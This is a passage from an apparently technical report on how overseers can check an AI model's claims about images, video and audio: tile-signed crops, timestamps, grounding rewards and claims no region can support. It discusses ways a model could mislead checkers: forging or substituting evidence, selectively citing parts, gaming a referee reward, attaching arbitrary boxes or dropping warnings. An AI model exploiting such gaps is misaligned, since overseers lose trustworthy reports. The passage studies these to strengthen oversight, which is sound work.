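A separate checker is useful only if the crop is genuine. If a trusted tool makes the crop, the model can't forge it, but someone could still replace the input file beforehand, so the file also has to be protected from changes.

The usual way to make changes to a file detectable is to sign its hash, a short string computed from the data that changes if any of the data change. In *The Birthmark Standard* (2026), a camera does this when it takes a picture, and the record for a later crop includes the hash of the parent image. Someone who has the parent image can compare it with the crop, but an overseer who may see only the crop cannot. A signature on the whole image doesn't help this overseer either. In a test reported in *PP-Mark* (2026), such signatures verified all 100 original images but none of the 100 that had been cropped and resized.

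Alpay and Alpay (2026), in *Revision-Bound Evidence Cuts*, solve this by signing an image in a way that allows someone to verify a piece of it. The scheme, published in October 2026, works as follows:

1. The signer divides the image into tiles of 64 by 64 pixels and computes a hash for each, covering its pixels, position and source.
2. The signer combines the hashes in pairs, then combines the results in pairs, until one hash is left. The signature covers this final hash, the number of tiles, the hash of the original file and a description of the context.
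3. Before receiving any evidence, the verifier fixes which crop of which signed image to expect, and which other tiles must accompany it.
4. The sender supplies the crop, the full pixels of every tile it touches, the required extra tiles, and the few other hashes needed to recompute the final one.
5. The verifier recomputes the final hash, checks it against the signature, rebuilds the crop from the tiles and accepts it only if every pixel matches.

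A 1920 by 1080 frame has 510 tiles at full resolution, and the proof for one tile needs at most nine other hashes, or 288 bytes. The verifier doesn't have to trust the sender, because changing a single pixel makes the check fail. The model could therefore deliver the crop itself, as long as it does not hold the signing key. The method gives up some privacy, because the verifier sees every tile the crop touches. A 100 by 100 pixel crop touches four to nine tiles, which contain up to 3.7 times as many pixels as the crop.

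An overseer can enforce rules about context by requiring tiles outside the crop. For a fixed camera above the shaft, the overseer could list the tiles that contain the shaft's rim, and the verifier would reject any crop of the barrier that arrived without them. With a body-worn camera, the rim appears in different tiles from frame to frame, so the overseer would have to use a general rule, such as requiring all neighbouring tiles, or rely on another system to find the rim.

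The signature has to cover the context as well as the pixels. In the *PP-Mark* test, all 100 signatures that covered only the image still verified after the testers changed the accompanying context, but none did when the signature also covered the context. On the building site, a signed time and camera number would prevent a model from presenting yesterday's image of a harness as today's.

Alpay and Alpay tested the scheme on 48 museum photographs. The verifier accepted all 576 genuine crops and rejected all 5,184 altered submissions, which included edited pixels, false coordinates, missing context tiles and wrong keys. It also rejected 864 substitutions, many of them built from valid proofs for a different image or resolution. The tests were constructed to check known rules, so they show that the program applies those rules correctly but don't show that it would withstand every attacker.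 The verifier requires an exact match, so it rejects a crop if its pixels have been recompressed, even harmlessly.

A valid proof does not show that the camera recorded a real scene, or that the crop supports the model's claim. Alpay and Alpay distinguish an item's origin from its support for a claim, and note that an authentic measurement cannot establish that a caption is true. The scheme could prove that a crop of straps comes from the worker's torso in the frame at 14:05, but the checker would still have to decide whether the straps belong to a safety harness or a backpack. If the overseer did not require the tiles behind the worker, the crop also may not show whether a line connects the harness to anything.

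## Timestamps as evidence for claims about video and audio

A signed crop from the frame at 14:05 can prove what a worker was wearing at that moment. But many claims about recordings are about change, such as whether the worker clipped on before stepping onto the planks, and no single frame can settle those.

### Instants, spans and tracks

**An instant** is a single time, such as 14:05:12, which a tool can use to extract one frame. It suits claims about how something looked, but it cannot show movement. For example, a frame of a boot above a rung is consistent with a worker climbing either up or down.

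A span gives a start time and an end time, so the event's duration is part of the model's claim. The clip between those times shows movement, but in a busy scene a checker may not know which of several workers to watch.

**A span with boxes** follows one object through the clip. *CaST-Bench* (2026), a test of questions about causes in videos, requires the start and end of each piece of evidence, a sentence describing it, and a box for each second of the span. *Evidence-Backed Video Question Answering* (2026) requires masks that track each object through one or more spans. A box for every frame leaves no gap in which the model could switch from one worker to another, but ten seconds of video at 24 frames a second would require 960 coordinates.

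**An audio segment** is also defined by a start time and an end time. It has no equivalent of a bounding box, so it contains every sound the microphone picked up between those times.

### Temporal IoU

Temporal IoU is the same overlap score as for boxes, measured in seconds. It is the time two spans share divided by the total time they cover together. Suppose a worker unclips a harness between 12 and 15 seconds into a 60-second clip.

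| Pointer | Shared time | Total time covered | Temporal IoU | Share of the event covered | Share of the pointer that shows the event |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10–16 s | 3 s | 6 s | 0.50 | 1.00 | 0.50 |
| 13–14 s | 1 s | 3 s | 0.33 | 0.33 | 1.00 |
| 0–60 s | 3 s | 60 s | 0.05 | 1.00 | 0.05 |
| 16–19 s | 0 s | 6 s | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.00 |

The score rightly penalizes the pointer to the whole clip, which covers the event but saves the checker no work. But it understates the usefulness of the last pointer, which misses the event by one second and scores no better than a pointer to the far end of the clip. A tool that added two seconds on either side of that pointer would show the checker the end of the event.

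Short events score low for the same geometric reason as small boxes. A span of the right length that starts half a second late scores 0.90 if the event lasts ten seconds, but only 0.29 if it lasts 0.9 seconds. In one example from *VideoZeroBench* (2026), a model cited a span from 135 to 137 seconds that covered the event but scored only 2.0%, so the event must have lasted about 0.04 seconds, or one frame of an ordinary video. A person could still find it by stepping through the two-second clip, so a timestamp with a low score can still be useful.

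However, the model often cites the wrong moment. *EG-VQA* (2026) found that strong models can answer questions correctly while citing evidence that doesn't locate the event.

### What frame sampling hides

Most models receive only a sample of a video's frames. If the frames are evenly spaced, the chance that at least one falls within an event is the event's length in seconds multiplied by the number of frames per second, up to a maximum of 1. An event lasting 0.4 seconds therefore has a 40% chance of appearing at one frame a second and an 80% chance at two. Seeing which way something moved takes at least two frames, and guaranteeing two frames within that event requires at least five frames a second.

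*Rethinking Video Agents* (2026) uses 1,000 questions about sports, combat, dance and other actions, such as which foot kicked a bucket. The evidence needed to answer a question lasts a median of 0.90 seconds. Annotators judged that 693 of the questions require 8 frames a second and 307 require 24.

The gaps between sampled frames are much wider in long recordings. In one test, *LongVT* (Yang, Wang and colleagues, 2025) gave models 64 evenly spaced frames from videos averaging 1,688 seconds, or one frame every 26 seconds. At that spacing, a 0.4-second event would appear in a frame about 1.5% of the time. The paper's own model first skims the video, then calls a tool with a start and an end time to get more frames from that stretch. With a denser first look (512 or 768 frames), it scored 42.0 on the paper's test of long videos, compared with 33.8 for its base model. The technology site tbreak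 reports that Google offers a similar mode for Gemini, which Google says finds split-second changes missed at one frame a second.

Giving a model more frames does not ensure a correct answer. In *Moment-Video* (2026), a test of brief events, Gemini-3.1-Pro's accuracy rose from 26.9% at one frame a second to 38.3% at five, then fell to 36.6% at sixteen. Two annotators reviewed the frames that open models received at eight frames a second. For every model, they found enough evidence in at least 278 of 300 cases, but the models answered only 21.2% to 31.6% of those cases correctly.

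The tool should cut the clip from the original file at its full frame rate, because the sampled frames the model received may omit whatever would refute the claim. The overseer should also know which frames those were. If a model cites 14:05:12.4 but received only the frames at 14:05:12 and 14:05:13, it has inferred what happened at that moment.

### Claims that need more than one timestamp

A claim about order, such as "The worker clipped on before stepping onto the planks", needs a timestamped span for each action. Two genuine spans in the right order can still mislead. The worker may have stepped onto the planks unclipped, gone back for the harness, and then stepped onto the planks again. The model can then cite the second step. To rule this out, a checker has to watch everything before the worker clipped on.

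To verify how long something lasted, the checker has to see the whole span, or sample it closely enough to catch any interruption that matters. Frames from 14:05 and 14:15 that both show an open shaft do not prove that it stayed open for ten minutes, since somebody could have covered it in between. If the claim is "exactly ten minutes", the clip must also show the cover coming off and going back on.

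A claim of **repetition** needs one pointer for each occurrence, and an exact count also claims that there were no others. Even correct pointers may not produce a correct count. *The Low Frequency Trap* (2026) gave Gemini three frames for every bounce of a ball, taken at the bounce and 0.1 seconds before and after it. The model no longer had to find the bounces, but its share of exact counts rose from 19.5% to only 68.6% at most. Counting the separate spans with a program would be safer than relying on a model's total.

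A claim about **cause** needs a chain of evidence. *CaST-Bench* averages its scores over every annotated link, so omitting one lowers the result. But time spans can establish only that the links occurred in a certain order. If a plank shifts and a worker stumbles one second later, the clips show both events but not whether the worker would have stumbled anyway.

### Putting times and boxes into the reasoning

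Some developers train models to cite evidence while they reason. Meng, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Open-o3-Video*, did this with a model of 7 billion parameters. When its reasoning mentions an important object, the model writes the object's name, a box and a time in seconds. The training had four steps:

1. Gemini 2.5 Pro wrote questions, answers and reasoning about videos, and supplied up to five key frames with boxes around one to three objects in each.
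2. The researchers removed boxes that covered over 80% of a frame. A second model looked at each crop and confirmed that it showed the named object. The researchers also discarded examples in which the reasoning mentioned a time or box that was missing from the annotations. This left 5,900 examples, which they combined with existing data.
3. The model learned the format by imitating about 30,000 examples.
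4. Reinforcement learning on about 36,000 examples then rewarded correct answers, the right format, accurate times and accurate boxes.

The model received 16 evenly spaced frames from each video, labelled with their times. During training, the researchers also added the annotated key frames where they had them, so that the input included the evidence. They did not add key frames in the tests.

If an annotator had marked a span, the time reward was the share of cited times that fell inside it. If the annotator had marked single moments, each cited time earned

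exp(−Δ² / 2σ²)

where Δ is the distance in seconds to the nearest marked moment and σ sets the tolerance. The box reward was the IoU between a cited box and the annotated box at the nearest marked moment, but only if the two times were within three seconds of each other. Otherwise it was zero.

The box reward depends on the time because objects move. A box drawn at 40 seconds may overlap the place where a worker stood at 12 seconds only by chance, or because it surrounds a large object that is always in view. Rewarding that overlap would teach the model to point at prominent objects regardless of when the event happened.

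Early in training, most cited times are wrong, so under this rule the box reward is nearly always zero and the model learns little about boxes. Meng and colleagues therefore started with σ = 4 and reduced it to 1. An error of three seconds received a reward of 0.75 at first and 0.01 later. The model's overall score on the main test, V-STAR, was 33.7 with the full method, 33.0 without this schedule, and 32.3 without the three-second rule.

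The reward has two gaps that matter to an overseer. It doesn't penalize extra boxes in the wrong place, because only the best box at each cited time counts. *VisionCoach* (Lee, Yu and colleagues, 2026) addresses this by averaging over several boxes and checking that the object's name matches. The reward also doesn't penalize leaving out an important moment, because the time reward is averaged over only the times the model chose to cite. In a sample of 150 questions, the model cited an average of 1.37 timestamps per answer.

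Meng and colleagues used the same sample to test whether the cited moments mattered. Removing the two frames nearest each cited time reduced accuracy from 68.7% to 66.0%, while removing the same number of random frames reduced it to 68.0%. The sample had 150 questions, so the first removal lost four correct answers and the second lost one. That difference is too small to show much about reliance on the cited moments.

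### A referee for each cited moment

Boxes drawn by annotators are expensive, and several moments may support an answer equally well. Xia, Lai and colleagues (2026), in *SER*, short for Semantic Evidence Reward, kept a similar pointer format but had a second vision-language model, the referee, judge the evidence. For each of the first three valid pointers in a response, the procedure is as follows:

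1. A program finds the frame nearest to the cited time among those the model received.
2. The referee gets this frame with the box drawn on it, a slightly enlarged crop, the question, the model's response and the correct answer.
3. It grades how well the crop supports the correct answer and how well the box fits the named object. The program converts both grades to numbers from 0 to 1.
4. The program multiplies the two numbers together and then by a time weight.

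Because the scores are multiplied, a tight box around an irrelevant object earns little, and so does a huge box that includes the right one. The time weight has the same form as in Open-o3-Video, with σ = 2, but is based on the distance from the cited time to the frame the referee saw. A relevant crop with a localisation grade of 0.5, cited two seconds away from that frame, earns 1 × 0.5 × 0.61 ≈ 0.30.

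This weight discourages the model from citing moments it was never shown, but it does not measure whether the model cited the right event. If frames are four seconds apart, any time in the clip is within two seconds of a frame, so the weight never falls below 0.61. A frame from long after the event can get full weight, and only the referee's relevance grade can reveal the mistake.

V-STAR tests both systems on 2,094 videos. It asks what happened, when, and where in the picture, once with the time before the place and once in the opposite order. In the table, mAM is the average of the three scores over both orders. The other summary score, mLGM, replaces each score s with −ln(1 − s) before averaging, which gives more weight to gains on scores that are already high. All values are percentages except mLGM, which the researchers also multiply by 100.

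| Model | Correct answers | Temporal IoU, time first | Box IoU, time first | Box IoU, place first | mAM | mLGM |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 60.8 | 16.7 | 6.5 | 3.0 | 26.8 | 38.2 |
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B, the starting point for both systems | 33.5 | 15.4 | 17.0 | 2.5 | 19.3 | 22.4 |
| Open-o3-Video | 61.0 | 24.5 | 25.4 | 6.0 | 33.7 | 46.6 |
| SER | 61.6 | 27.9 | 30.7 | 5.1 | 35.7 | 49.6 |

GPT-4o dates from 2024, so the comparison is weak evidence about the best general models now. Of the two trained systems, SER locates events somewhat better, although both answer about equally well. Both draw much worse boxes when they must give the place before the time.

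The most useful figure for an overseer is how often the answer, the time and the place are all right. SER met the benchmark's criteria for all three in 18.3% of cases when it gave the time first. It answered 61.6% of questions correctly, so only about three in ten correct answers came with both a time and a box that met the criteria.

A model can answer correctly but cite the wrong timestamps. In one example that Xia and colleagues chose, an adult in a gymnastics clip leans on a chair for the first 6.5 seconds. Open-o3-Video correctly answered that the adult leans on a chair, but cited 29.8 and 32.0 seconds as evidence. An overseer who checked those frames would have rejected a true claim.

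On 750 cases, the referee's reward had a correlation of 0.71 with human ratings, compared with only 0.17 for box overlap (IoU). But the referee's reward could also be exploited. When Xia and colleagues doubled its weight in one version, box IoU fell from 18.5% to 0.5%. An overseer could not use this referee directly anyway, because it has to be given the correct answer.

### Rewarding each step of the reasoning

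Open-o3-Video and SER combine all their rewards into one number for each response, so when a response has one good pointer and one bad one, the reward doesn't distinguish between them. *TimeThink* (Li, Guo and colleagues, 2026) gives each reasoning step its own reward. Each step cites a span, and its reward is the highest temporal IoU between that span and any true segment. The training algorithm applies this reward only to the words of that step, and applies the final-answer reward to the whole response.

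Suppose the evidence lies at 10–15 and 40–45 seconds. A step that cites 10–15 gets a reward of 1 because it matches one segment exactly. A step that cites 10–45 contains both segments but gets only 5/35 ≈ 0.14. If the reward averaged over all true segments instead, the step citing 10–15 would get only 0.5, even though a single step doesn't need to cover both segments.

On Charades-STA, a test of locating described actions, adding the step reward raised the average temporal IoU from 49.3% to 54.3%. Averaging over segments gave 52.9%, and a yes-or-no reward for exceeding a threshold gave 51.1%. The fully trained TimeThink reached 55.3% on this test and 35.8% on NExT-GQA, which asks for an answer and its evidence. On NExT-GQA, 29.1% of its responses gave a correct answer and cited a span at least half of which showed the evidence. On CGBench, which uses longer videos, its average IoU was only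 5.55%.

Yang and colleagues found another reason to penalise long spans. When they rewarded the model for the share of the true span it covered, it could score well by widening its spans. Its average IoU on Charades-STA was 21.6%, compared with 27.2% when they rewarded IoU instead.

TimeThink's reference segments are made by software that splits each video at its cuts and a large vision-language model that scores each piece for relevance. The boundaries therefore follow the editing, and any mistakes in the scoring carry over into the reference segments. Step rewards do at least make the model cite times. Time-R1, an earlier model, was rewarded only for its final span and format, and Zheng, Yin and colleagues (2026) found in *Temporal-Aware Reasoning Optimization for Video Temporal Grounding* that just 8.3% of its reasoning contained explicit timestamps.

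### Timestamps for speech and other sounds

In *Listen First, Then Answer*, Jeong, Mousavi and colleagues (2026) trained audio models to cite segments of speech. They first used a version of Whisper, a speech recogniser, to find the start and end of every word in their recordings. The models then learned to give the times of a quoted phrase. The average temporal IoU for the 7-billion-parameter Qwen2.5-Omni rose from 0.23 to 0.72.

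The second stage used reinforcement learning, with a reward of 1 point for a correct answer and up to 0.5 points for timestamps. A response got the full 0.5 if it had one timestamped piece of reasoning, less if it had more than one, and 0 if it had none. The reward didn't depend on whether the timestamps were right, so a correct answer with a random timestamp scored as high as one with the correct segment.

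The finished model still cited better evidence than the original. Jeong and colleagues transcribed the cited segments with Whisper and scored how well the transcripts matched the model's explanation. The finished model scored 0.56, compared with 0.27 for ordinary step-by-step reasoning. A version trained without the timestamp reward scored 0.22, although its answers were almost as accurate (74.2% correct, compared with 74.5%). In this test, the timestamps improved checkability much more than accuracy. But Whisper also supplied the timestamps used in training, so a consistent error in its transcripts could go unnoticed.

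*Augmenting Large Audio-Language Models with Frame-Level Grounding for Fine-Grained Temporal Perception* (Shi, Song and colleagues, 2026) uses a separate network to time sounds. An audio-language model interprets a description such as "a dog barks", and the network scores every 20-millisecond frame for that sound. A program smooths the scores, applies a threshold and joins neighbouring frames into segments. With Qwen3-Omni as the language model, the average IoU was 76.4% on the AudioGrounding test and 55.6% on TACOS, which has more detailed descriptions. Qwen3-Omni alone scored 60.9% and 49.6%.

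The researchers then let Qwen3-Omni call the network as a tool while answering 609 questions about time.

| Type of question | Without the tool | With the tool |
|---|---|---|
| Start or end | 53.5% | 82.6% |
| Duration | 50.9% | 83.0% |
| Order | 71.5% | 74.2% |
| Counting | 43.9% | 45.6% |
| All questions, including other types | 57.8% | 71.3% |

The tool hardly helped with counting because it can merge two sounds into one segment or split one sound into several. It smooths its scores by taking the median over 15 frames, or 0.3 seconds. If the scores followed the sound exactly, this would erase an isolated hammer blow shorter than 0.16 seconds and close an equally short gap between two longer sounds.

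### Checking an audio segment

A person can listen to the timestamped segment, which also reveals tone, hesitation and background noise. A blind overseer can do this without help, but would need help to check a crop of an image. However, listening exposes the speaker's voice, and a short segment may leave out the sentence that shows a remark was a joke.

A speech recogniser can transcribe the audio at a cited timestamp. If the model claims that the foreman said "clear the scaffold", a program can compare that quotation with the transcript, much as it could check a quotation from an article against the text. But the transcript may be wrong, especially for names, accented speech or noisy recordings, and a match does not show who spoke.

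For other sounds, a checker can run a sound detector, such as the network that Shi and colleagues built, to test for an alarm or a saw without giving anybody the recording. If the model and the detector both mistake a reversing lorry for an alarm, though, they will agree on a false claim.

Overlapping sounds are a problem for listeners, speech recognisers and sound detectors. If a saw runs while the foreman shouts, cutting a shorter segment cannot remove the saw, whereas a smaller box can often exclude a neighbouring object. A listener may not make out the words, and a recogniser may drop or replace them. When two people talk at once, a recogniser may also join their words into a sentence that neither of them said. A detector that scores each sound separately can report both the saw and the shout, but cannot recover words that the saw has drowned out. Recordings from several microphones or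 software that separates voices may help. Separated audio is partly a reconstruction, so the checker should keep the original segment alongside it.

### The cost of checking a span

The videos in the LongVT test average 1,688 seconds, or about 28 minutes. Checking a ten-second span with a five-second margin on each side takes 20 seconds, about 1.2% of the time it takes to watch a whole video. For an eight-hour shift, checking 60 such spans would take 20 minutes.

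These savings depend on correct pointers. Suppose the overseer watches the whole recording whenever a span fails to show the claimed event. If the pointer is right with probability p and the recording lasts T seconds, the expected checking time is

20 + (1 − p) × T

| Share of correct pointers | Expected checking time for a 1,688-second video | Share of the full length |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 20 s | 1% |
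| 90% | 189 s | 11% |
| 41% | 1,016 s | 60% |

The last row uses SER's result on V-STAR, where about 41% of SER's correct answers came with an acceptable time. V-STAR's clips average under two minutes, so the rate for half-hour videos could well be lower.

The overseer can avoid the long search by rejecting every claim whose span fails. Checking then takes 20 seconds per claim, but with SER's pointers the overseer would also reject nearly three-fifths of the true claims. A faster second step than the long search is to return the failed pointer and let the model cite one more span, which adds another 20 seconds. The overseer should limit the number of attempts, because otherwise the model could keep submitting clips until the checker misread one.

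## Claims that cannot be tied to a region or a moment

Asking a model for another span is pointless if no span could support its claim. "The generator gets louder over the afternoon" describes the whole recording, and any ten-second clip from it contains only a steady hum. An overseer who rejects every claim without a working pointer would lose true claims like this one, as well as warnings such as "the footage is too dark to tell", which affect how far to trust the rest of the report.

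### Why one region is not enough

Some claims describe the whole image. If a model says that a photograph is blurred, a blurred crop doesn't prove it, because the background is often out of focus even when the subject is sharp. The only accurate box goes around the entire image, so it doesn't narrow down where to look. Claims about lighting, style and mood have the same problem. In *PadChest-GR*, radiologists often drew no box for osteopenia (low bone density) or over-expanded lungs, which show across much of the X-ray.

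Relations and comparisons can involve distant parts of an image. Checking "the crane on the left is taller than the crane on the right" requires two regions, one near each edge of the picture. A single box that contains both cranes also contains everything between them.

A gradual change, such as the generator's rising noise, has no distinct event that a timestamp could mark. Claims about order or duration are easier to timestamp because each event has its own span.

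When a claim is about something hidden, the checker can see only what covers it. If the claim is "the worker has a harness on under the jacket", the crop can show only the jacket. The object may also lie outside the picture. In *Flickr30k Entities*, Plummer, Wang and colleagues (2015) had crowd workers link phrases in photo captions to boxes. One of their examples of a phrase that needs no box is "the camera" in "pose for the camera", because the camera taking the photo is not in it.

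Claims about intention and other inferences from context go beyond what is visible. A crop can show a man on a ladder below a lamp, but not that he intends to change the bulb. Some inferences are much safer than others. Under the annotation rules in *Can Humans Dream of Electric Sheep?* (2026), "This is a street in Paris" is acceptable if the Eiffel Tower stands in the background, but "This is a beach in Thailand" is a hallucination if the beach could be anywhere in the tropics. A box around the tower is useful evidence, although the checker has to know that the tower is in Paris.

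A claim that something is absent also can't be tied to a compact region, unless the missing thing has an expected place. *Absence is Presence* (Jiang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a manhole without a cover.

### How often this happens

Rahman, Rahman and colleagues (2026), in *Step-Level Visual Grounding Faithfulness Predicts Out-of-Distribution Generalization...*, checked the reasoning of eight models on short video clips, indoor navigation and household tasks. Their procedure was automatic:

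1. A parser extracted the objects, actions, times and spatial relations from each reasoning step.
2. A program matched the times to video frames.
3. An object detector, a tracker and an action recogniser looked for the extracted items in those frames.
4. The program labelled each step supported, unsupported or unverifiable.

On average, 14.2% of the steps were unverifiable, for four reasons.

| Reason | Share of unverifiable steps | Share of all steps |
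|---|---|---|
| Abstract claim | 42% | 6.0% |
| Occlusion | 31% | 4.4% |
| Unclear reference | 18% | 2.6% |
| Complex relation | 9% | 1.3% |

An unclear reference is a fault in the wording, not in the scene. If "it is next to the other one" is reworded as "the cup is next to the kettle", a checker can look for both objects.

The 14.2% also depends on the tools. The detector could recognise 80 types of object and the action recogniser 400 actions, and claims about anything else counted as unverifiable. A harness is not among the 80 types, so a claim about one could have been counted as unverifiable even if the harness was in plain view. Parser errors could have lowered the figure. The parser missed 16% of the items it should have extracted from a test set of 200 steps, so a step could pass with part of it unchecked. Human annotators agreed with 86% of the automatic labels on 120 steps, but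 if that sample was typical, it contained only about 17 unverifiable steps, too few to test the "unverifiable" label well.

All eight models date from 2024 or earlier. The prompts asked for visual observations tied to particular times, so ordinary descriptions may contain more claims without a region.

Other datasets have similar figures, although they count different things. In the captions that Plummer and colleagues used, 20.9% of the people, things and scenes mentioned had no box. In *PadChest-GR*, radiologists left 11.7% of 7,037 abnormal findings without a box. In *Davidsonian Scene Graph*, Cho, Hu and colleagues (2023) divided 160 prompts for image generators into their smallest claims. Of these claims, 11.3% concerned the whole image, such as "bright lighting", and another 24.3% were relations.

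People who can see the whole image rarely have this difficulty. *VisExMEM* asked annotators to judge 8,735 claims about images, and they chose "cannot judge" for only 2.07%. Those claims covered objects, attributes, actions, relations, counts and negations but had no category for style or mood, so the figure for all claims could be higher.

### Claims that the image leaves undecided

Visual entailment is the task of deciding whether an image supports a statement, contradicts it or leaves it undecided. In *Atomic Visual Entailment*, Vethiappan, Soydaner and Wijnholds (2026) built a system that splits each statement into atomic claims and collects twelve answers from two small vision-language models. Some answers come from judging the statement as a whole and others from working through its parts. A small classifier then chooses the final label, which was correct for 80.3% of the test statements.

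The system adds boxes only after it has chosen the label. A language model takes the explanation from one of the agreeing answers and extracts a short phrase for something visible. The detector Grounding DINO then searches the image for what the phrase describes. The phrase names the content that supports the statement or, if the image contradicts the statement, what is there instead. For the false statement "A skater is being photographed", the phrase was "person on bicycle".

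Undecided statements, which the image neither supports nor contradicts, get no box because their explanations describe information missing from the image. For the statement "the cyclist is training for a race", a box around the cyclist would be accurate but would give no evidence of a race, and an overseer might mistake it for support.

This rule works only if the label is right. The classifier recognised 68.2% of undecided statements and labelled the others supported or contradicted, so the system would normally look for a box for nearly a third of the statements that should have none. The boxes cannot correct a wrong label, because the system draws them after labelling.

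Vethiappan and colleagues tested the boxes on 5,000 statements that the image supported or contradicted. The extracted phrase matched something in the human annotations in 86.9% of the supported cases and 77.3% of the contradicted ones. The rate was lower for contradictions because the evidence is often a missing object or a wrong attribute. When the phrase matched, the top box had an IoU above 0.5 with the annotated region in 83.7% of cases.

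Some claims about an image can be settled even though no single region shows them, such as "the photograph is blurred". Others, such as what a cyclist in the photograph is training for, cannot be settled from the image at all. A report should therefore distinguish "no single region shows this" from "the image does not show this".

### Linked pointers and measurements

Several linked pointers suit claims about relations and comparisons. *VisExMEM* allows more than one region for a relation or an action. The tool has to display the crops in a way that preserves the relation. If the claim is that one crane is taller than another, enlarging each crane to fill the checker's screen would make them look equally tall, so the tool should show both crops at the same scale and show where each came from. Even then, the crane that looks taller may just be closer to the camera.

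Linked pointers can also help with claims about things hidden from view. An earlier frame may show the worker putting on the harness before the jacket. The claim that the worker is wearing a harness then rests on that frame and on the assumption that the worker did not take it off.

For gradual change, a measurement is usually better than a set of clips. A program can plot the sound level

L = 20 log₁₀(r / r₀)

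where r is the root-mean-square amplitude of the sound in each short stretch of the recording and r₀ is a fixed reference. If r doubles between 14:00 and 16:00, the level rises by about 6 decibels. The overseer can inspect the whole curve without hearing anyone speak, which also protects privacy. But the curve does not identify the cause, and the level would also rise if somebody moved the microphone closer to the generator.

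A common way to score an image's sharpness is to apply a filter that responds to edges and take the variance of the result. Blur weakens edges and lowers the score, but a sharp photograph of a blank wall also scores low. The score is more informative when the overseer can compare it with the scores of other frames of the same scene from the same camera.

Rahman and colleagues checked claims about the camera's own movement, such as "I turned left", against depth maps, the apparent motion of the image and logs of the camera's position. Such claims appeared in 18.4% of the navigation steps. Across the navigation and household tasks, they verified 78% of these claims. Claims about mood or intention are harder to check this way because no instrument measures either directly.

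### Splitting "the site looks orderly"

A claim with no region of its own may have parts that do. The building-site claim could become four narrower ones.

| Part | What the checker needs |
|---|---|
| The planks are in stacks | A box around each stack, and a search for loose planks |
| The walkway is free of rubble | The whole walkway |
| Every floor opening has a cover or a barrier | The whole rim of each opening, and a search for other openings |
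| Tools are in their racks | A box around each rack, and a search for loose tools |

Splitting a claim preserves the parts a checker can test. It also shows which part failed, so a blocked walkway doesn't discredit an accurate claim about planks. Splitting helps with undecided statements too. In the data for *Fine-Grained Visual Entailment* (2022), the image supported 54% of the parts of such statements. Cho and colleagues also record which questions depend on others, so their method would skip the question of whether tools are in a rack if there is no rack.

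Splitting a claim such as "the site is orderly" into smaller claims loses the standard behind the word "orderly". A model that chooses the parts can choose only those that are true, which is a form of selective citation. The overseer can prevent this by writing the list of parts beforehand, but the claim then becomes "the site meets this list".

The checks can also miss how the parts are arranged. Every stack may be neat while one of them blocks the emergency exit, and the four checks would not necessarily reveal this. The list does not specify how to combine the results either, for instance whether a site that passes three of the four checks is orderly.

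Splitting a description can remove even the hedge in "looks". The prompt that *IntroConformal* (2026) uses for this step turns phrases such as "appears to" into direct assertions. It also omits evaluative claims such as "a serene backdrop", so it might drop the claim about order.

Splitting statements into parts has had mixed results in experiments. When Vethiappan and colleagues had models judge each part in isolation instead of the full statement, 468 wrong answers became right, but 644 right answers became wrong. Showing the parts together worked slightly better than using the full statement. In *VisExMEM*'s tests, prompts that split a description into claims raised three models' average scores by 3.6 to 5.1 points but lowered some individual scores.

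The rule for combining the parts may explain some of the difference. The isolated method accepted a statement only if every part passed. If a checker judges each part correctly 90% of the time, and its errors are independent, a true statement with four parts passes only 66% of the time. *VisExMEM* averages the scores of the parts, so one error affects the result less. But averaging can hide a serious fault, such as an open shaft on a site that passes every other check.

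### Labelling a claim "no location"

The remaining option is to let the model state that no pointer applies. *Look Back, Think Ahead* (2026) distinguishes two reasons for this. When a model predicts which regions the next reasoning step needs, an empty list means the step needs no further visual detail, and "null" means the model cannot judge. Under the instructions, the model must not draw a box around the whole image and should prefer "null" to a large box.

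An overseer would need a few more labels, such as "whole scene", "hidden" and "inferred", because each kind of claim needs a different check. An inference should also cite the observations behind it. *Look Where You Say You're Looking* (2026) separates reasoning steps that observe something in the image from those that plan or deduce, and ties only the observations to the image. In the Paris example, the observation "the Eiffel Tower is in the background" would have the box, and the claim about the city would cite that observation.

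Models may not use such labels reliably. Li, Li and colleagues (2025), in *GroundingME*, gave 25 models descriptions with small errors that made them match no object in the image. Most of the models never declined to draw a box. Training one of them on examples with no matching object raised its rate of correct refusals from 0% to 27.9%. *Teaching MLLMs to Say No* (2026) also reports that models invent coordinates when the prompt demands a location. Both papers concern objects that are absent from the image, and models may behave differently when a claim is true but cannot be tied to a region.

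### What happens if only located claims earn credit

Rewarding only claims with pointers could encourage models to attach arbitrary boxes or to stop making claims that cannot be tied to a region. This prediction is based on reasoning about incentives, and no published study appears to have tested it on whole-scene claims.

Suppose a model gains 1 point if the checker accepts its pointer, loses 1 point if the checker rejects it, and gets nothing for a claim without a pointer. Attaching a box raises the model's average score whenever the chance of acceptance is above 50%. For "the site looks orderly", a box around almost any tidy corner might pass. If the chance is 90%, the box adds 0.9 − 0.1 = 0.8 points on average, although it proves very little. For "the footage is too dark to tell", a dark crop might not persuade the checker, and the model would score just as well by leaving the warning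 out.

Rewarding the "no location" label does not solve this by itself. If the label earns 0.3 points, the model would still draw the arbitrary box around the tidy corner. It would also start using the label for claims that do have a region. If it can find the right region only 60% of the time, pointing earns an average of 0.6 − 0.4 = 0.2 points, less than the label. It could also rephrase a doubtful claim to avoid a check, for example by writing "the worker seems well protected" instead of "the worker wears a harness".

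One remedy is to allow the label only for certain types of claim. *HippoCamp* (2026), a benchmark for agents that search personal files, allows an empty list of evidence only for abstract planning steps. Any step that reports a file's content or contributes directly to the answer must cite evidence. For images, a separate program could decide which claims may omit a pointer, and the model would earn credit for those claims only if they passed another check, such as a measurement or a judgement by a trusted machine that has the whole image.

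Some evaluation methods discard these claims. In *FaithScore* (2023), annotators separate descriptions of the image from analysis based on common sense, and skip the analysis when they look for errors. *The ART of Composition* (2024) extracts only phrases for things that somebody could point to, and excludes phrases about blur, culture and history. These filters are reasonable for testing how well a model locates objects. But if developers used them to choose training data or rewards, models would get no training in reporting that a picture is too blurred to trust.

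## Tests of automatic checkers with and without pointers

When a claim does refer to a region of the input, a pointer should make it easier to check. To measure how much easier, Rodriguez and Rohrbach compared checkers that receive crops with checkers that do not. They used SIEVES, their system that withholds an answer when the evidence for it looks weak.

### How SIEVES scores an answer

A vision-language model must zoom in on an image at least once before it answers a question about it. A smaller model, the selector, then reads the question, the whole image, the reasoning, the crops and the answer. It gives three scores between 0 and 1:

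- correctness, the chance that the answer is right
- localisation, the chance that the crops contain the relevant region
- coherence, the chance that the crops agree with the answer

The selector's confidence is a weighted sum of these scores, with weights of 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1.

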